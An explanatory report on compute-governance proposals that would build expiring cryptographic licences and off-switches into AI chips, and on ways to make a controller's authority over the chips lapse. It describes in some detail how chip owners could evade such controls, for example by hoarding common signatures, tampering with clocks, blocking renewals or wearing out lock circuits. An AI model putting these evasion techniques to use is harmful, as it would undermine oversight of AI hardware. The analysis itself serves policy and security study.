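# Hardware and cryptographic expiry of authority over AI chips

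## The proposals and the two things that can expire

The largest AI models need many thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can design or manufacture them. Researchers and governments therefore see controlling the chips as a possible way to regulate AI, an approach known as compute governance. Most current rules rely on people and paperwork, such as export licences and reporting duties. A smaller set of proposals would build enforcement into the hardware. A chip would need periodic cryptographic approval to keep working, and a regulator or a group of states could stop it and all chips like it by withholding that approval.

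A power of that kind could easily outlast the emergency that justified it. The chips or the cryptographic keys might be able to enforce an end to it, so that it lapses unless several parties act to renew it, but no known AI chip has such an expiry. The closest proposals are easy to misread because "expiry" can refer to the chip's permission to run or to the power of whoever grants that permission. In this report, the *controller* is the body, or group of bodies, that can give or withhold approval, and the *owner* is whoever physically possesses the chips.

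### Signatures, keys, firmware and sunsets

A *digital signature* is a short piece of data, attached to a message, that lets a recipient check who approved the message and whether anyone has altered it since. The signer has two mathematically linked numbers: a *private key*, which stays secret, and a *public key*, which anyone can have. The signer's software combines the private key with the message to produce the signature. The recipient then uses the public key to run a calculation that succeeds only if the signer used the matching private key on that exact message. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one, so a manufacturer can openly put a public key into every chip it sells, and the chips will still accept messages only from the holder of the private key.

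In the hardware proposals, the message is a *licence* that lets a chip do a set amount of work or run for a set time. A valid signature is evidence that somebody used the private key, but not that they still had the right to use it. A licence signed with a stolen key would therefore pass the check.

*Firmware* is the low-level software that starts before anything else on a device and controls how the hardware behaves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how Nvidia's H100, an AI processor already in commercial use, has keys fused onto it at the factory and verifies the signature on its firmware at start-up. Whoever holds the chip maker's *firmware signing key* therefore controls which firmware the chip accepts, and could replace the software on it, including any that counts down to the expiry of someone's authority.

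A *legal sunset* is a clause that ends a law or a power on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it, which it may well do. It is the older, non-technical way to put a time limit on a power.

### Three signatures a week

Vitalik Buterin's short proposal for a hardware scheme, in *d/acc* (2025), raises most of the issues. Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, had written an essay the year before that argued for speeding up defensive technologies. Critics concerned with AI safety answered that superintelligence might be only about six years away, too soon to rely on defences alone, and that somebody would also have to slow the dangerous work. In reply, Buterin first suggested legal liability, above all for the users of AI systems. He would support the hardware scheme if he became convinced that the world needed something stronger.

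Buterin's proposal aims to make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware with a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives weekly signatures from all three of a set of major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The number of key holders who must act together, here three of three, is called the *quorum*. The signatures would be the same for every device, and Buterin adds that the chips could even require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain. Any machine could use the week's signatures after their release, so the three bodies would have no practical way to keep one data centre running while stopping the rest.

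Buterin thinks the time gained matters because a year of preparation in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency. He also thinks computing power is a durable target for regulation. He saw cost thresholds in proposed Californian legislation start to look fragile within months, as developers trained strong models cheaply, while the quality of AI systems has continued to depend heavily on hardware over several generations. Cutting available computing power by a factor of ten to a hundred might decide a fast contest between a runaway system and the people trying to stop it.

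The rest of his case concerns abuse. Militaries seem to him the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments exempt their own militaries from safety rules by default. Such exemptions are difficult when a signature works for every device or for none. He prefers a limit that applies to everyone over export controls, which require trusting one side. He would leave consumer machines out of the scheme, and he expects the nuisance of going online every week for a signature to create pressure against extending it to laptops.

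Buterin's argument against exemptions is good as far as the signatures go, but it depends on every manufacturer fitting the trusted chip, which he relies on random inspection to ensure. His claim that the mere capability "would cause little harm to developers" before anyone uses it assumes that no signer misses a week by accident and that no attacker interferes. He does not name the three bodies or explain how each would reach its decision.

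Buterin also states no end date for the signers' power to impose a pause, although a licence lasts a week and a pause lasts one to two years. He calls both liability and the hardware pause "only temporary stopgaps", because whatever a supercomputer can do today a laptop will probably do five years later. The signers' power would become less useful as ordinary computers caught up, but it would not end. Even ten years on, any machine with the trusted chip inside would still stop in the first week without signatures. If new industrial hardware carried the same chip, the same three keys would again control the most capable machines.

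### One chip and one missed renewal

Take a single chip in a data centre, and suppose that a signed message due by midnight on Sunday never arrives.

If the missing message was the week's licence, the chip stops on Monday, or in some designs becomes extremely slow. This is *permission expiry*. The owner still has the chip and the electricity to run it, but can't do anything useful with the chip until the controller signs a new licence. The controller doesn't have to issue an order or even know where the chip is. This *stop on silence* design strengthens the controller, because it can stop or slow the chip simply by not renewing the licence.

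Suppose instead that the missing message was a renewal of the controller's own mandate, which, for example, a group of national parliaments must sign once a year. On Monday the chip runs and no longer requires weekly licences, so the controller can't stop it by refusing to sign. This is *authority expiry*, and with respect to the mandate the design is *run on silence*. Inaction weakens the controller, because it must win fresh consent before the deadline to keep its power, while its opponents need only wait.

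The hardware and the missed deadline are the same in both cases, and either scheme could truthfully be said to "expire by default". In the first, the chips stop working unless the controller allows them to continue, while in the second, the controller loses its authority unless others choose to extend it. Buterin's scheme is of the first kind, because the owner's permission to use the chips expires by default every week.

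A legal sunset would not fill the gap on a stop-on-silence chip, because the chip checks signatures and has no access to the treaty. If the treaty that sets up the three bodies ended their mandate after, say, five years, and the bodies obeyed the law, they would stop signing, and within a week every covered machine in the world would halt. The same would happen if one of the bodies dissolved or lost its key, since all three must sign. To avoid the shutdown, the bodies would have to issue a final licence that never expires, assuming the chips had been built to accept one, or keep signing without a mandate. The first option depends on the goodwill of those who are losing power, and the second ignores the sunset. Ending the controller's legal authority therefore does not by itself free the owner, and may instead shut down the owner's machines.

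Permission expiry burdens the controller as well as the owner, and authority expiry has drawbacks too. Weekly licences require the controller to act 52 times a year, and if much of an economy runs on the chips, it will be under heavy pressure to keep signing. Under authority expiry, the controller's power may lapse a day before somebody badly needs it. The owner also has less reason to cooperate. With permission expiry, an owner wants the controller's messages to get through because the chip stops without them. With authority expiry, an owner who would like to be rid of the controller has every reason to block the renewal, perhaps just by unplugging a cable.

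A designer could put both on the same chip, with weekly licences inside a yearly mandate. The chip would stop if it missed a licence, but it would be released from control if the mandate was not renewed. It would then have to distinguish a mandate that nobody renewed from a renewal that the owner blocked, and in both cases it receives no message.

### What exists at the end of 2026

Nvidia, whose chips most of these proposals target, has been their largest obstacle in industry. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejects both secret access and remote shutdown for its processors, which are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as in AI data centres. Nvidia mainly argues that a built-in switch is a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", whereas sound security practice is to layer defences so that no one flaw can bring a system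 down. Its historical example is the Clipper Chip of 1993, a US encryption device with built-in government access. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and by Nvidia's account the mere existence of that access undermined users' confidence. Nvidia calls a hardwired switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control", but it accepts features such as remote wipe on a phone because the user chooses and controls them.

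Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in this, but its points still deserve an answer, and authority expiry answers only some of them. It would meet the complaint about permanence, but would do little about hackers during the term, because the chip would still need a working circuit that can stop it. A quorum makes forgery harder but not sabotage. A forger would need all three of Buterin's keys, while someone who only wanted to stop the world's AI hardware would need to disable just one signer for a week.

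American legislation has moved towards tracking where chips are and away from disabling them. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it, would have required exported AI chips to verify their location. It also included a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* took this to include degraded performance or a kill switch. The bill limited its annual reviews of new mechanisms to a few years but set no end date for the location requirement.

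Later drafts addressed the worry about kill switches. The version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the annual defence bill in June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), provides that nothing in it may be construed to direct the Commerce Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Supporters overstate this clause. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The June wording only keeps the statute from serving as an order to build one, and a neighbouring clause leaves the Secretary's other enforcement powers intact. The Action Fund has a stronger case for the technique it favours, which times a signal between the chip and a known server to place the chip within about 50 miles.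 This technique needs only a software update, and a chip in the wrong country would keep computing.

By early December 2026 the Act was close to passage. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the final defence package with minimal changes. Congress had not yet published the final text or passed the package. According to Eastland, the measure calls for location tracking or inventory monitoring of chips sent abroad. Nvidia had by then softened its position on tracking. Martin (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the company will require "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio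 per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the tool as an open-source program that collects data from servers with read-only access. It can help reveal that a chip has moved, but it does not stop the chip from running.

Ansari rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms of compute governance as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". The ratings come from published literature, and Ansari chose the more cautious one where sources disagreed, so they summarise expert opinion rather than test results. Export controls and physical inspection are rated currently deployable. Off-switches embedded in the chip, which could enforce a stop, require R&D, meaning that plausible designs exist without working prototypes. Remotely slowing or disabling chips also requires R&D, but its political rating is "speculative" because many states would refuse to give anyone else that much leverage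 over them. Ansari also cites an estimate that such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years before enough of the chips were in use.

Multiparty approval, which distinguishes Buterin's scheme from a plain kill switch, rates lowest. Ansari considers it for individual training runs, a narrower use than keeping all industrial hardware running from week to week, and still finds no prototype. None of the 20 mechanisms provides a way to end a controller's power. The closest Ansari comes is to ask, as an open question about multiparty approval, what the system should do when a signatory fails to respond.

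## Licences that a chip must keep renewing

Engineers have given permission expiry far more attention than authority expiry. Its usual form is *offline licensing*, in which an AI chip works only while it has an unspent licence from a regulator. The chip needs no connection to the regulator, because the owner can obtain the licence as a small file and load it by hand. Two reports from January 2024 describe the idea in general terms, one by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers and the other by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation.

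### The firmware design of 2024

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version that a chip maker could deliver quickly. Each licence contains a number of clock cycles (a processor's basic time steps), one chip's identity number, and a serial number. The regulator signs all three together. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in a little under seven days.

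When the chip starts, it looks in its memory for a licence. It checks that the signature is valid under the regulator's public key, that the identity number matches its own, and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number, adds the cycles the licence grants to a meter, and begins work. The meter counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it does no computing.

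The design needs three hardware features:

- *Firmware verification*, the signature check at start-up, keeps the owner from removing the licensing code.
- *Rollback protection* prevents a return to older firmware, which the maker also signed but which has no licensing code in it. It depends on a *monotonic counter*, a stored number that the hardware allows to go up but never down.
- *Secure non-volatile memory* keeps its contents without power and is hard for the owner to rewrite. It holds the chip's identity number and the record of used licences.

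Petrie inferred from Nvidia's product brief that the H100 already had all three, but could not tell how much protected memory was free. The amount of free memory limits how short a licence can be. One secure way to record used licences is to burn spare one-time fuses on the chip, and Petrie guessed that a chip might have tens or hundreds left. If each licence uses one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a working life of five years needs licences that last about 18 days. With 20 fuses, each licence would have to last three months, and a regulator who wanted to stop the chip might have to wait nearly that long.

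Petrie thought that, in the best case, an update could bring offline licensing to new and already sold chips within 12 months, and a sturdier hardware version could follow in two to four years. Ansari's 2026 survey still classed remote disabling as needing research and development. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so whoever holds the chip maker's firmware signing key could substitute a different public key and take the regulator's place.

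### The nonce design of 2025

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moved the licence check from firmware into the chip's circuits. A firmware check is a single point of failure against an attacker with physical access and good equipment. Petrie's design spreads thousands of small *security blocks* across the chip, each performing a simple operation that the chip needs. A block might route data, for example, sending a packet left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. If parts of the chip stop doing such jobs, the whole computation comes out wrong. The design's security depends on the assumption that nobody can defeat most of the blocks without ruining the chip.

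A renewal takes five steps:

1. The block generates a *nonce*, a number used once, which here consists of 128 random bits.
2. The owner collects the nonces from the chip's blocks and sends them to the controller.
3. The controller signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce, and the owner passes it back to the block.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own wiring and, if it is valid, adds a set amount to a stored *usage allowance*.
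5. Each operation that the block performs takes one off the allowance, and at zero the block stops.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so an owner who restarts the chip loses whatever was left and must make a new request.

The nonce replaces the 2024 design's record of used licences. An old licence answers an old nonce, so it fails against a new one, and the block doesn't need to remember which licences it has accepted. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one at about 1 in 10²⁵, assuming 36 trillion past licences. The stated inputs are a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day for five years, which gives only 3.65 trillion. The higher total would fit 10,000 blocks per chip. The chance of a match is negligible with either total. Even with 1,000 blocks per chip, the controller would have to sign two billion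 licences a day, or about 23,000 a second.

The blocks take up very little space. Checking a signature requires roughly 9,000 logic gates at four transistors each, and Petrie estimates a complete block at under 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion. Ten thousand blocks would add 400 million transistors, or about 0.5% of the die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits). These figures are calculated from published circuit sizes, not measured on a working chip. Area may not be the main drawback. Petrie warns that thousands of extra blocks could complicate the physical layout, and that a faulty block could stop a chip whose owner is authorised to use it. Each renewal also sends about 10 kilobytes out of the chip, which may worry operators of *air-gapped* data centres, which have no outside network connection.

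Petrie wires the controller's public key permanently into the block so that nobody can alter it after manufacture, by accident or on purpose. This is sensible protection against an owner substituting a different key. But it also prevents anyone from retiring the key, so under this design the controller's authority lasts as long as the chip does.

### Why a missing licence stops the chip

Petrie rejects the alternative of letting a chip run until it receives an order to stop, because no signal can be relied on to reach a chip that is shielded, disconnected from the internet and in an unknown location. A chip that stops when its licence is not renewed does not need to receive a signal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which Petrie wrote with Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, makes the stronger claim that refusing renewal is the only reliable way to switch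 off a chip remotely. The owner ultimately controls what information reaches the chip and could block an order to stop, but gains nothing by blocking a licence.

The argument is persuasive for stolen or smuggled chips, but less so for a large data centre at a known address, where inspectors could visit or a court could order the power cut. Petrie concedes that direct physical control is the most straightforward way to govern computing, and presents the off-switch as a remedy for chips in places with limited oversight. A scheme that covered every industrial chip would shut down any chip whose renewal didn't arrive, even though the controller could contact many of the owners directly.

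Every failed delivery would hurt those owners, since a chip responds to a broken network link as it does to a refusal. If the controller permanently lost its keys, the chips would stop for good. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, which leaves time to restore the connection or to send nonces and licences by satellite or on a storage device. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also suggests delivering licences to air-gapped chips on a physical drive. But longer licences also give a hostile owner more time to keep computing after the controller has decided to stop renewing them.

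### Licences measured in time or in work

A licence can expire on a set date or after a certain amount of work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* allows for either, with work counted in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI computing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a licensing system as a combination of licences, meters and "throttling actions" that slow or stop an unlicensed chip. A meter could count arithmetic operations, transfers to memory, traffic between chips, energy or clock cycles, among other things. What it counts affects which uses the licence restricts. A limit on traffic between chips would mainly restrict training or running a model across many chips, whereas a limit on clock cycles would apply to almost anything the chip does.

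Petrie chose clock cycles for the 2024 design because every AI chip can count them and they are the closest substitute for running time. The design was meant only to switch chips on or off, so a finer measure would have added little.

Suppose every owner receives a final licence the day before a pause. If the licence lasts seven calendar days, all the chips stop together a week later. If it allows seven days of full-speed work, a busy data centre still stops after a week, but a chip that works a tenth of the time can last for ten weeks. A controller who needs a definite stopping date would therefore prefer a time limit. A work limit instead caps how much computing can still take place, however slowly the owner uses it up, which may be more useful if the worry is one large training run.

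A time limit requires the chip to know the date, even after a power cut and when its owner controls its surroundings, while a work limit needs only a reliable counter on the chip. With either measure, smaller licences let the controller stop a chip sooner but make owners renew more often. O'Gara and colleagues leave the right size as an open question and also ask how to check licences across hundreds of thousands of chips.

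### Leases already on sale for data-centre GPUs

Nvidia already sells time-limited licences for some uses of its data-centre GPUs, the graphics processors that also serve as AI chips. The licences cover its virtual GPU software, which lets virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical server) use a GPU. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, a virtual machine borrows a licence from a server when it starts and returns it when it shuts down. The lease lasts one day by default, but can last from 10 minutes to seven days. When it expires, the machine must obtain another.

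A virtual machine without a licence starts at full capability and then loses it in stages. After 20 minutes, the software limits graphics to 15 frames a second and slows programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on GPUs. After 24 hours, the limit falls to three frames a second and CUDA stops working. The restrictions end once the machine acquires a licence, as Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference* explains. This mild form of stop on silence is still current, since Nvidia was updating the documentation in November 2026.

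Nvidia's opposition to kill switches does not quite contradict this. The limits are in software the customer has bought, not in the chip, and the customer sets the length of the lease on its own machine. For some kinds of deployment, the software checks nothing and Nvidia relies on the licence agreement alone. The product shows that data centres can operate with expiring licences, but it is weak evidence that licences would restrain an owner determined to escape them, because it wasn't built for that.

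A short lease lets a controller stop use quickly only if the controller itself handles the renewals. Nvidia lets a customer run the licence server on its own premises, with no link to Nvidia, after downloading a file of licences and installing it by hand. In recent versions, that file is valid for three years from the download. A virtual machine at such a site may renew its lease every day, but it renews from the customer's own server. If Nvidia decided to cut the customer off, the decision might take up to three years to have any effect. The token that directs a machine to its licence server lasts even longer, 12 years by default according to Nvidia.

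Ordinary faults also affect the leases. Nvidia (2026) warns that a machine may fail to obtain a licence if its clock differs from the server's, commonly because one of them missed the change to or from daylight saving time. Nvidia lists this as "Not a bug", since the check protects the lease. A licence may also stay checked out for seven days if someone powers off a virtual machine without shutting it down properly. Nvidia (2025) recommends a shorter lease to customers who run out of licences this way.

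Through Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues cite, Intel has sold licences that unlock certain functions of a processor. These are closer to licences for the chip itself, and their purpose, like that of Nvidia's leases, is commercial.

### A chip left idle for 40 weeks

Suppose a controller approves every chip each week for 40 weeks and then declares a pause. One chip has been switched off in a warehouse the whole time, and its owner now turns it on.

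Under Petrie's 2025 design, the chip's blocks produce new nonces that nobody has signed. The controller declines to sign them, and the chip does nothing. It cannot use the 40 weeks of approvals that other chips received, because each approval is a signature on a different nonce.

The outcome could be very different under Buterin's common weekly signatures. He does not specify how a chip would tell whether a signature is current. Suppose that it uses a monotonic counter and accepts any genuine signature with a higher week number than the last one it used. The warehouse chip has used none, so it can accept the signature for week 1, run for a week, then accept the one for week 2, and so on through all 40. The owner need not have saved the signatures, because the same ones went to everyone and may still be on a public blockchain. Forty weeks would cover more than three-quarters of a one-year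 pause and nearly two-fifths of a two-year one.

The pause could still work despite this. Chips that had been in use throughout would have no signatures in reserve and would stop within a week. If 5% of the world's covered computing power had sat idle for all 40 weeks, the pause would still cut the available total by about 95%, within Buterin's target of 90–99%. However, an owner who expected a pause and meant to ignore it would have good reason to keep some chips in storage, because their unused signatures would let them run during the pause.

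Three obvious remedies don't fully solve the problem. A factory could set each new chip's counter to the current week, but that would not help with chips that have already shipped. The controller could declare old signatures void, but the owner can keep the announcement from reaching the chip. Buterin's optional proof of publication on a blockchain would not rule out the old signatures, because they were published too.

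In 2024, Petrie proposed addressing stockpiling through *attestation*, in which the chip must produce a signed report that it has used its earlier licences before the regulator grants more. This works only if the regulator can withhold the next licence from an owner who is hoarding them, and with a common signature it cannot do so without refusing every other owner too.

Even with nonces, a chip could save up approval for later under the 2025 design by staying switched on and renewing its licence without working, because the allowance falls only when the chip performs operations. Petrie's description includes no maximum allowance. A cap of, say, one week's work would limit the reserve. The reset at power-on already clears it for chips that have been in storage.

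### Freshness against equal treatment

A licence has to be *fresh*, meaning that the chip can verify it was issued recently, and Buterin also wants it to be the same for every chip. Each of the two designs meets only one of these requirements. A nonce makes a licence fresh by tying it to a number that did not exist until the chip made its request. But each chip's number is different, so the controller must answer each request separately and can leave some unanswered. A common signature prevents the controller from choosing between chips, but gives a chip no evidence of when it was made. Using the current date instead of a nonce would meet both requirements, because the date is new each week and the same for every chip, but the chip would need a trustworthy source of time.

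Many advocates of chip licensing want the controller to be able to refuse licences to one owner. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a continuing signed certificate for each chip, partly so that a controller could switch off a diverted batch. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking offline licences as a penalty for actors who exceed limits on computing. Under Petrie's 2024 design, a regulator that found chips missing during an inspection could stop licensing only those chips. A controller could do none of this if every chip accepted the same signature.

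The same selectivity would let a controller exempt its own military or punish a company it disliked, which is what Buterin wants to rule out. It also lets the controller attach conditions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* notes that renewal could depend on a chip reporting its activity or location, or on its compliance with other limits. With weekly licences, the controller could add a condition every week. The controller could also favour owners who support renewing its mandate, so chip-specific licences may make its power harder to end as well as easier to abuse.

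### Signing many nonces in one batch

Petrie's design has one signature per nonce, but a controller could keep the nonces and sign a whole batch at once by using a *hash tree*, a standard method from other areas of computing. Software pairs up the nonces and calculates a short fingerprint, or *hash*, of each pair, then pairs the fingerprints and repeats the process until only one remains. The controller signs that last fingerprint. Each block receives the signature and the few fingerprints it needs to recalculate the path from its own nonce to the signed one.

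For a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, one round of renewals involves a billion nonces. A tree of that size has about 30 levels, so each block would need 30 fingerprints, or just under a kilobyte at the common size of 32 bytes each. One signature would then replace a billion, and three signatures would be enough if three bodies had to act together. Each block would need an additional circuit to calculate the fingerprints, and Petrie's estimate of 40,000 transistors doesn't include that circuit.

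Batching preserves freshness because every nonce in the tree is still new, but it does less to ensure that chips are treated equally. Once the tree is complete, the signers can't exclude a single chip from their approval, but whoever assembles the list can omit that chip's nonces beforehand. If the list were published before signing, an excluded owner could see the omission and complain, and the signers could promise to reject an incomplete list. A chip can't enforce that promise because it can check only that its own nonce is in the tree.

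Owners could instead submit their nonces anonymously. Because nonces are random, a controller that didn't know who had sent them would struggle to target a particular owner. But it also couldn't refuse smuggled chips or ask a suspected hoarder for attestation. If the controller requires owners to identify themselves, an owner it refuses may have only a few days to get the decision reversed before the current licence expires.

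## How a chip can tell that the controller's power has ended

For the controller's authority to expire, the chip needs a way to permanently stop requiring licences, which the licensing designs lack. The trigger could be a date, a number of renewals or an amount of work. In Petrie's 2025 design, thousands of security blocks each halt when their allowance reaches zero. A designer could give each block a one-time fuse to mark the end of the controller's term, and a block with a blown fuse would keep working after its allowance ran out. One fuse for the whole chip would be cheaper, but anyone who blew it early would bypass every block at once.

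Under permission expiry, the owner gains if the chip's clock runs slow, because a week's licence then lasts longer, whereas under authority expiry a fast clock helps the owner by ending the controller's term sooner. A safeguard against one kind of cheating may therefore do nothing against the other.

### A clock on the chip

A clock needs an oscillator that ticks at a known rate, a counter to add up the ticks, and electrical power for the controller's whole term. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a *guarantee processor*, a small auditable processor that would monitor an AI chip and enforce agreed rules on its use. It lists a reliable real-time clock among the processor's requirements, since rules that depend on time need one.

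Without a battery, a clock stops whenever the chip loses power, so a five-year term would last six years if the chip spent one of them unplugged. The sturdier of the enclosures that Petrie and Aarne consider would permanently disable the chip if anyone broke in. Such an enclosure would probably contain a battery anyway, which could also keep the clock running.

The owner can also change the clock's speed. Many clocks are timed by a quartz crystal outside the chip, and a replacement that vibrates twice as fast would end a five-year term in two and a half years. An oscillator inside the chip is harder to reach, but its rate varies with temperature and voltage, which the owner controls. In 2024, Petrie suggested that a chip could compare several of its own clocks to detect tampering. Such checks would deter tampering only if a mismatch carried a penalty for the owner, such as losing the rest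 of the current licence. Under authority expiry, the equivalent penalty would be to restart the controller's term, but then any fault, whether accidental or caused by the controller, would prolong the controller's power. A gentler rule would use the middle reading of three clocks, so that no single clock could end or extend the term.

The length of the term also affects how much the expiry matters. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that a generation of AI chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. If a chip were made just before that launch, a five-year term would end more than a year after the leading developers had stopped needing it, so its owner would gain little from the expiry and the controller would lose little.

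### Counting renewals or work

A chip can detect the end of a controller's term without a clock by counting renewals. Petrie describes a version of the security block that keeps a permanent count of licences instead of relying on random numbers. It stores the count in *antifuses*, tiny open links that a high voltage permanently closes. Each licence uses one antifuse, so about 2,000 are enough for daily licences over five years. Petrie uses the count only to make each nonce unique, but a designer could add a rule that the block runs without licences once the last antifuse has closed. With weekly licences, a five-year term would need about 260 antifuses.

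The high voltage comes from outside the block, and Petrie warns that an attacker might be able to disable it. If this left the counter stuck, the owner could keep reusing the same licence under permission expiry, but under authority expiry it would only delay the owner's release, so the owner has good reason not to interfere with the voltage. The owner would rather advance the counter, but each step requires the controller's signature.

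Counting licences gives the controller too much control over its own term. It could double the term without anyone's consent by making each licence last two weeks instead of one. If it refused all licences, the count would stop. Buterin's pause, which could last two years, would therefore use up none of the term, and a controller that never signed again would never lose its power. The chip could count requests instead of approvals, but an owner could then use up the term by making 260 requests in an afternoon. Limiting requests to one a week would require a clock.

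A limit based on work has the same problem, because a chip that the controller has stopped does no work and so gets no closer to the limit. The chip could become free after about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ cycles, which is five years of continuous running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The total would have to survive a power cut, which the allowance in Petrie's 2025 design does not. Owners could run pointless calculations to reach the total sooner, or feed false signals to the meter. Both kinds of count limit how much approval the controller can give out before the chip is free, but not how long it can withhold approval.

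### Parts that wear out

*Lemonade from Lemons* (Deng, Feldman and colleagues, 2017) proposes using the wear of electronic parts, normally a nuisance, as a security feature. The hardware would fail after roughly a set number of uses, which limits how many times an attacker can try to break in. The paper's example is a smartphone whose owner logs in up to 50 times a day for five years, or about 91,250 times. Hardware built to last for that many logins would serve the owner and still limit a thief's guesses.

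In the phone, wear ends access, much as permission expiry does. For authority to expire this way, wear would have to break the part that keeps the chip locked. Each licence check would wear that part a little, and the chip would run freely once the part broke. One advantage is that neither a new signature nor a firmware update can mend a broken part, so a controller that wanted a longer term couldn't simply reset the count.

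The owner would want to break the part early, and could use heat and high voltage to make its circuits age faster. *GANGRENE* describes an attack that exploits the limited number of times flash memory can be rewritten, a limit that has been falling as manufacturers shrink the circuits. A phone's owner has no reason to wear out its memory, since that ruins the phone, but an AI chip's owner would have a reason to wear out the lock, since that would free the chip from the controller.

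Wear is also imprecise. Deng and colleagues describe their limit as statistical, since individual parts fail earlier or later than average. A chip with thousands of security blocks would become fully usable only after nearly all their locks had failed, which could be long after the average lock failed. Wear from licence checks also accumulates with use rather than with time, so a pause would suspend it too.

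### A signed statement that the date has passed

A chip can also get evidence of the date from a signed message sent from outside. For example, five organisations in different countries could each run a *time server*, a computer that signs the current date, and the chip could accept a date when any three of them have signed it.

Under permission expiry, the chip would have to send the servers a nonce, because otherwise the owner could replay last month's date to extend an old licence. If the controller's authority ends on a fixed date, the chip needs only a signed statement that the date, for example 1 January 2032, has passed. That statement remains true, so the chip doesn't need to check how recent it is. The servers could sign it once and publish it for every chip, including one that had been in a warehouse for years. This avoids the conflict between freshness and equal treatment that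 affects licences. The owner wants the chip to receive the statement, so delivery is not a problem either.

A security block could probably check the statement with the circuit it already uses for licences, if the manufacturer also wired in the time servers' public keys. The matching private keys would have to stay secure until 2032. The operators of any three of the five servers could release every chip early, and nobody could restore a blown fuse. If three servers closed down or lost their keys, the remaining two couldn't release the chips. Requiring all five signatures would make early release harder, but any one operator could then keep the controller in power by refusing to sign. Alternatively, the controller could prepare a release message at the start that nobody can unlock before the date.

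### When no message arrives

The danger that justified the controller's power may outlast a fixed expiry date, so a designer may prefer a term that others can renew. Suppose, as before, that a group of parliaments must renew the controller's mandate by 1 January each year, and that on 2 January a chip has proof of the date but no renewal. The chip can't tell whether the mandate lapsed or the owner blocked the renewal, so it must respond the same way in both cases.

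| What happened | If silence frees the chip | If silence stops the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody renewed the mandate | The chip runs freely, as intended | The chip stops, although the controller's power has ended |
| The owner blocked the renewal | The owner has ended the controller's power | The chip stops until the owner delivers the renewal |

A chip that stops receiving messages from its controller could either run without restriction or shut down, and neither rule works alone. Under the first, owners can end the controller's power by blocking its messages. Under the second, every chip stops working if the controller dissolves. A grace period doesn't help, because an owner who can block a message for a day can usually block it for a month. Putting the renewal of the controller's power in the same file as the weekly licence isn't enough either. If a chip without a renewal still became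 unrestricted on 1 January, its owner could reject every file from mid-December and lose only about two weeks of computing.

The more promising approach is to have the chip stop when it receives no messages, but let the owner free it by presenting evidence that the controller's mandate has lapsed. The owner is then responsible for delivering a message that it wants the chip to receive. If the mandate has a fixed end date, the time servers' statement of the date is enough. If the mandate is renewable, the chip also needs evidence that no renewal exists, because the owner has an incentive to present the date and withhold the renewal.

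### Proving that nobody renewed

Nobody can prove that a secret renewal of the controller's power doesn't exist, so the rules have to recognise only renewals that appear in a particular public log before the deadline. A *public log* is a record that anyone can read and that its keepers may add to but not alter. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

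One possible procedure has five steps:

1. Before the chips leave the factory, the manufacturer wires in the public keys of the log keepers and time servers. Each yearly term has its own numbered slot in the log.
2. If the parliaments renew the mandate, they publish the signed renewal in the slot for the coming year.
3. At the deadline, the log keepers close the slot. They then sign a fingerprint of the whole log, along with the closing date.
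4. If the slot is empty, the owner downloads the signed fingerprint and the few other fingerprints that link the empty slot to it through a hash tree.
5. The chip recalculates the path and checks the log keepers' and time servers' signatures. If everything matches, it blows the release fuse.

If the slot contains a renewal, the calculation for an empty slot gives the wrong fingerprint. The owner then has no proof to present, so the chip continues to require licences even if the owner hides the renewal from it. The closing date is essential because a copy of the log from November would show an empty slot even if the parliaments had renewed in December. For a log with room for a million entries, the proof needs only 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes, and the same proof works for every chip.

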